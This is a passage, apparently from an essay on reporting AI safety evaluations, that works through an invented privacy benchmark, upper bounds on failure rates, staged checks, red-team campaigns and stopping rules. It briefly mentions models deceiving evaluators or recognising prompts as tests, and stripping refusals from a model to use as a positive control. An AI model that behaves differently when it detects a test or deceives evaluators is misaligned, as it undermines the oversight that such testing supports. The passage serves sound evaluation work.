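Regulators have also begun to address weak elicitation. Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that pose systemic risks, the code calls for state-of-the-art elicitation that reduces the risk of missing an ability or being deceived by the model. Evaluators must also match the effort they realistically expect from people who might misuse the model. Plain questions alone would not meet that standard. However, the code's named risks include weapons and cyberattacks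 but not ordinary privacy violations, so developers may have no such duty for the privacy category.

### The privacy result, written out

The invented benchmark's privacy result might appear in a developer's report as a single sentence:

> No harmful outputs were observed.

Suppose the evaluators then carried out some of the checks described in earlier sections. They could write:

> We sent 50 English privacy prompts to each of eight models and collected one reply per prompt, without jailbreaks or tools. The automatic judge flagged none of the 400 replies. It had caught an estimated 67% of harmful replies in the benchmark as a whole, so two people also read all 400 and found no harm. For each model, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for prompts like these is 5.8%, assuming that the prompts were independent and the readers missed nothing. When we gave the same prompts to a copy of one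 model that no longer refuses, it failed on 30 of the 50. We did not test reworded prompts, other languages, long conversations or search tools, and we did not check whether the models recognised the test.

This takes about a minute to read, is much harder to mistake for a claim that the models never reveal private information, and shows the next evaluator where to look.

### What to check next, and when to stop

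An evaluator with a limited budget should start with the cheapest checks:

1. Look through the records for missing results, abstentions, rounded percentages and blocked replies.
2. Read the 50 prompts, and ask the models whether a responsible assistant should refuse them.
3. Have people read all 400 replies without seeing the judge's verdicts.
4. Run the prompts on a positive control, and give the ordinary models a harmless task that needs the same skill.
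5. Write more prompts, including reworded requests, other languages and long conversations, and give the models a search tool. Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes at least 299 independent prompts per model.
6. Check whether the models recognise the prompts as tests. If they do, build new prompts from real conversations.
7. Run adaptive red-team campaigns, starting each one afresh, and run the same campaigns on the positive control.
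8. If the developer wants to claim that a model is incapable, remove its refusals and train it on examples of the task.

If a check reveals a fault in the test, the evaluator should fix it and repeat the affected earlier steps before starting the later ones. For example, a red-team campaign is wasted if the judge can't detect an address in the replies.

Once people confirm a first failure, the evaluator can stop searching for one, because the task is now to estimate a failure rate. If no failure appears, the evaluator needs a target for how much evidence is enough. Kaur calculates this target by multiplying the starting odds that the model is unsafe by how many times worse it would be to release an unsafe model than to delay a release unnecessarily.

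Suppose releasing a model with a serious privacy weakness would be 20 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the starting odds of such a weakness are even. The evidence must cut those odds by a factor of at least 20 to justify release. The red team described earlier breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so one clean campaign cuts the odds by a factor of 9 and two cut them by a factor of 81. The evaluator can stop after two clean campaigns. If the money runs out after one, the evaluator should report what the tests found and mark the safety claim as not established.

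Evaluators should set the target before testing, or they may be tempted to stop as soon as the result suits them. Kaur recommends publicly registering the harm categories, sampling plan and decision rule in advance.

### Cost and secrecy

Developers may object that this reporting takes too much work. Kaur replies that a laboratory already has the data for every field when it runs the test. That is true of the counts, and the laboratory can calculate upper bounds from them in seconds. It is not true of the detection rates, because measuring how often a red team breaks a positive control takes repeated campaigns. A reasonable compromise is to require the counts and bounds for every category, and the detection rates only where a developer relies on a zero to justify releasing a model.

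Publishing weak spots is a more serious concern. If a developer writes that it never tested biological weapons requests in a particular language, attackers may try that language first. But developers can publish counts, bounds and judge accuracy without giving anybody a working attack, and share the more sensitive details in confidence with a regulator or independent evaluator. Kaur also proposes that independent bodies keep some test prompts private, which would prevent both attackers and developers from preparing for them.

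A developer may have a commercial reason to leave out the upper bound on the failure rate. A buyer who sees "upper bound 5.8%" beside one model and "no harmful outputs" beside another could easily choose the second, even if both had 0 failures in 50. A developer that reports the bound will be at a disadvantage unless its competitors have to report it too.
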